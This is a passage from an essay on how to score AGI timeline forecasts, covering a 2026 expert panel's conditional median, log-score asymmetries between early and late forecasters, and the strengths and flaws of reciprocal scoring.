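The best-known late date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, surveyed in spring 2026. Their median year for AGI was 2050, but the experts were asked to assume that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by the median year suggests about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from a panel don't combine exactly. A scorer who enters 2050 without the assumption would therefore make the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it did.

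Suppose a late forecaster spreads 40% evenly over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, while an early forecaster gives 40% to 2027 alone. If 2027 passes without AGI, the late forecaster gains a lead of about 0.5 in log score. If AGI arrives that year, the early forecaster gains a lead of about 3.2. This difference isn't a bias against sceptics, because the late forecaster was almost certain that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2027 and so deserves little extra credit for being right and a large penalty for being wrong.

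Indicators should count against late dates too. The panel underestimated some recent benchmark results, as the previous section described. A panellist who still says 2050 may have a good reason, such as doubting that benchmarks measure the ability to do a whole job. But "benchmarks don't matter" can become an excuse, just like "I was only early", unless the panellist names evidence that would change their date.

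Someone who expects slow progress could write their own version of *AI 2027*. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wanted a much slower timeline through 2028, with predictions for the same benchmarks, so that readers could compare the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Naam already has a suitable measure, the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, and would only need to predict what it will be at the end of 2027.

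### When the question may never be settled

Some questions about AI may have no agreed answer, even in 2100. For such questions, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021, which scores forecasters on how closely they predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. Nobody has to wait for the event. If each group expects the other to work hard and reason well, the best strategy may be to look for the right answer.

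In tests on questions with known answers, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. The method is promising for producing a careful group estimate, but it is a bad way to judge minority calls. Suppose someone believes AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and expects the other group's median to be 10%. That person would expect to score best by saying 10%. The rule rewards forecasters for hiding the disagreement that a scorer wants to study. Two groups that share a mistake will also both score well.

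It would be better to ask forecasters for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's median in a year. That prediction can be scored when the year is up, whether or not AGI has arrived. If a forecaster repeatedly expects the panel to move towards them and it doesn't, they should ask why their evidence isn't persuading its members.
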